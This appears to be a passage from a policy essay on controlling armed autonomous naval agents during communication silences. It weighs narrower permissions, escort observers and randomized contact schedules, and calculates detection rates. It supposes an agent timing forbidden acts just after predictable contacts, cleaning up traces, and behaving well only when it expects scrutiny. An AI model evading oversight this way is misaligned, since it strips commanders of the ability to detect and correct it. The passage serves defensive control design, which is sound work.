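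Narrower permissions are the most dependable safeguard, because they limit the damage whether the agent is disobedient, mistaken or deceived, and they don't rely on penalties. They also reduce an armed platform's usefulness more than any other safeguard does, since a vessel that may not fire can only scout, but they barely affect vehicles meant for scouting or supply. Commanders who order a silence can narrow the permissions and confirm the change while they still have contact. After the silence, the slow recovery that Oktenli recommends in his Modern War Institute article would give reviewers time to look at the record before the agent was allowed to fire again.

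A nearby observer can be less effective than a full control room and still deter an agent. In the deterrence model, catching 29% of forbidden acts is enough. A crewed boat could follow an unmanned one and exchange light signals with it, but this would expose sailors to the danger the unmanned boat was meant to spare them. The observer also needs time and a clear view of what the agent is doing. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's warning that an operator who reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgment.

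Irregular contact is the one safeguard that already suits EMCON, because a regular schedule helps enemy direction finders. It also makes it harder for the agent to hide a forbidden act. Suppose that the act leaves visible traces for two hours and that each contact in that time has a 60% chance of revealing them. If contact comes exactly every four hours, the agent can act just after one contact and clean up before the next, so live monitoring never catches it. If contacts come at random, once every three hours on average, they catch the act about 33% of the time. Later review raises the total chance of detection to 53%, which is just enough to deter the act worth 5. If random contacts average one every four hours, the total is 48%, which is not quite enough.

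*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends random audits because agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. But ordinary emission control (EMCON) practice gives the schedule of silences to both ends of the link, so the agent can predict them even if they look random to the enemy. To prevent this, the separate controller would have to keep the schedule secret from the agent.

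Headquarters also has to keep to the schedule. Chen and colleagues show that when an agent remembers its earlier tests, testing it a random number of times works only if the principal commits to that in advance. In the field, headquarters will always have a good reason to skip a contact that might draw fire, and an agent that has seen enough skipped contacts can expect the next one to be skipped too. If planners load the schedule into the controller before departure, it will keep making contact, even when a cautious commander would have canceled the transmission.
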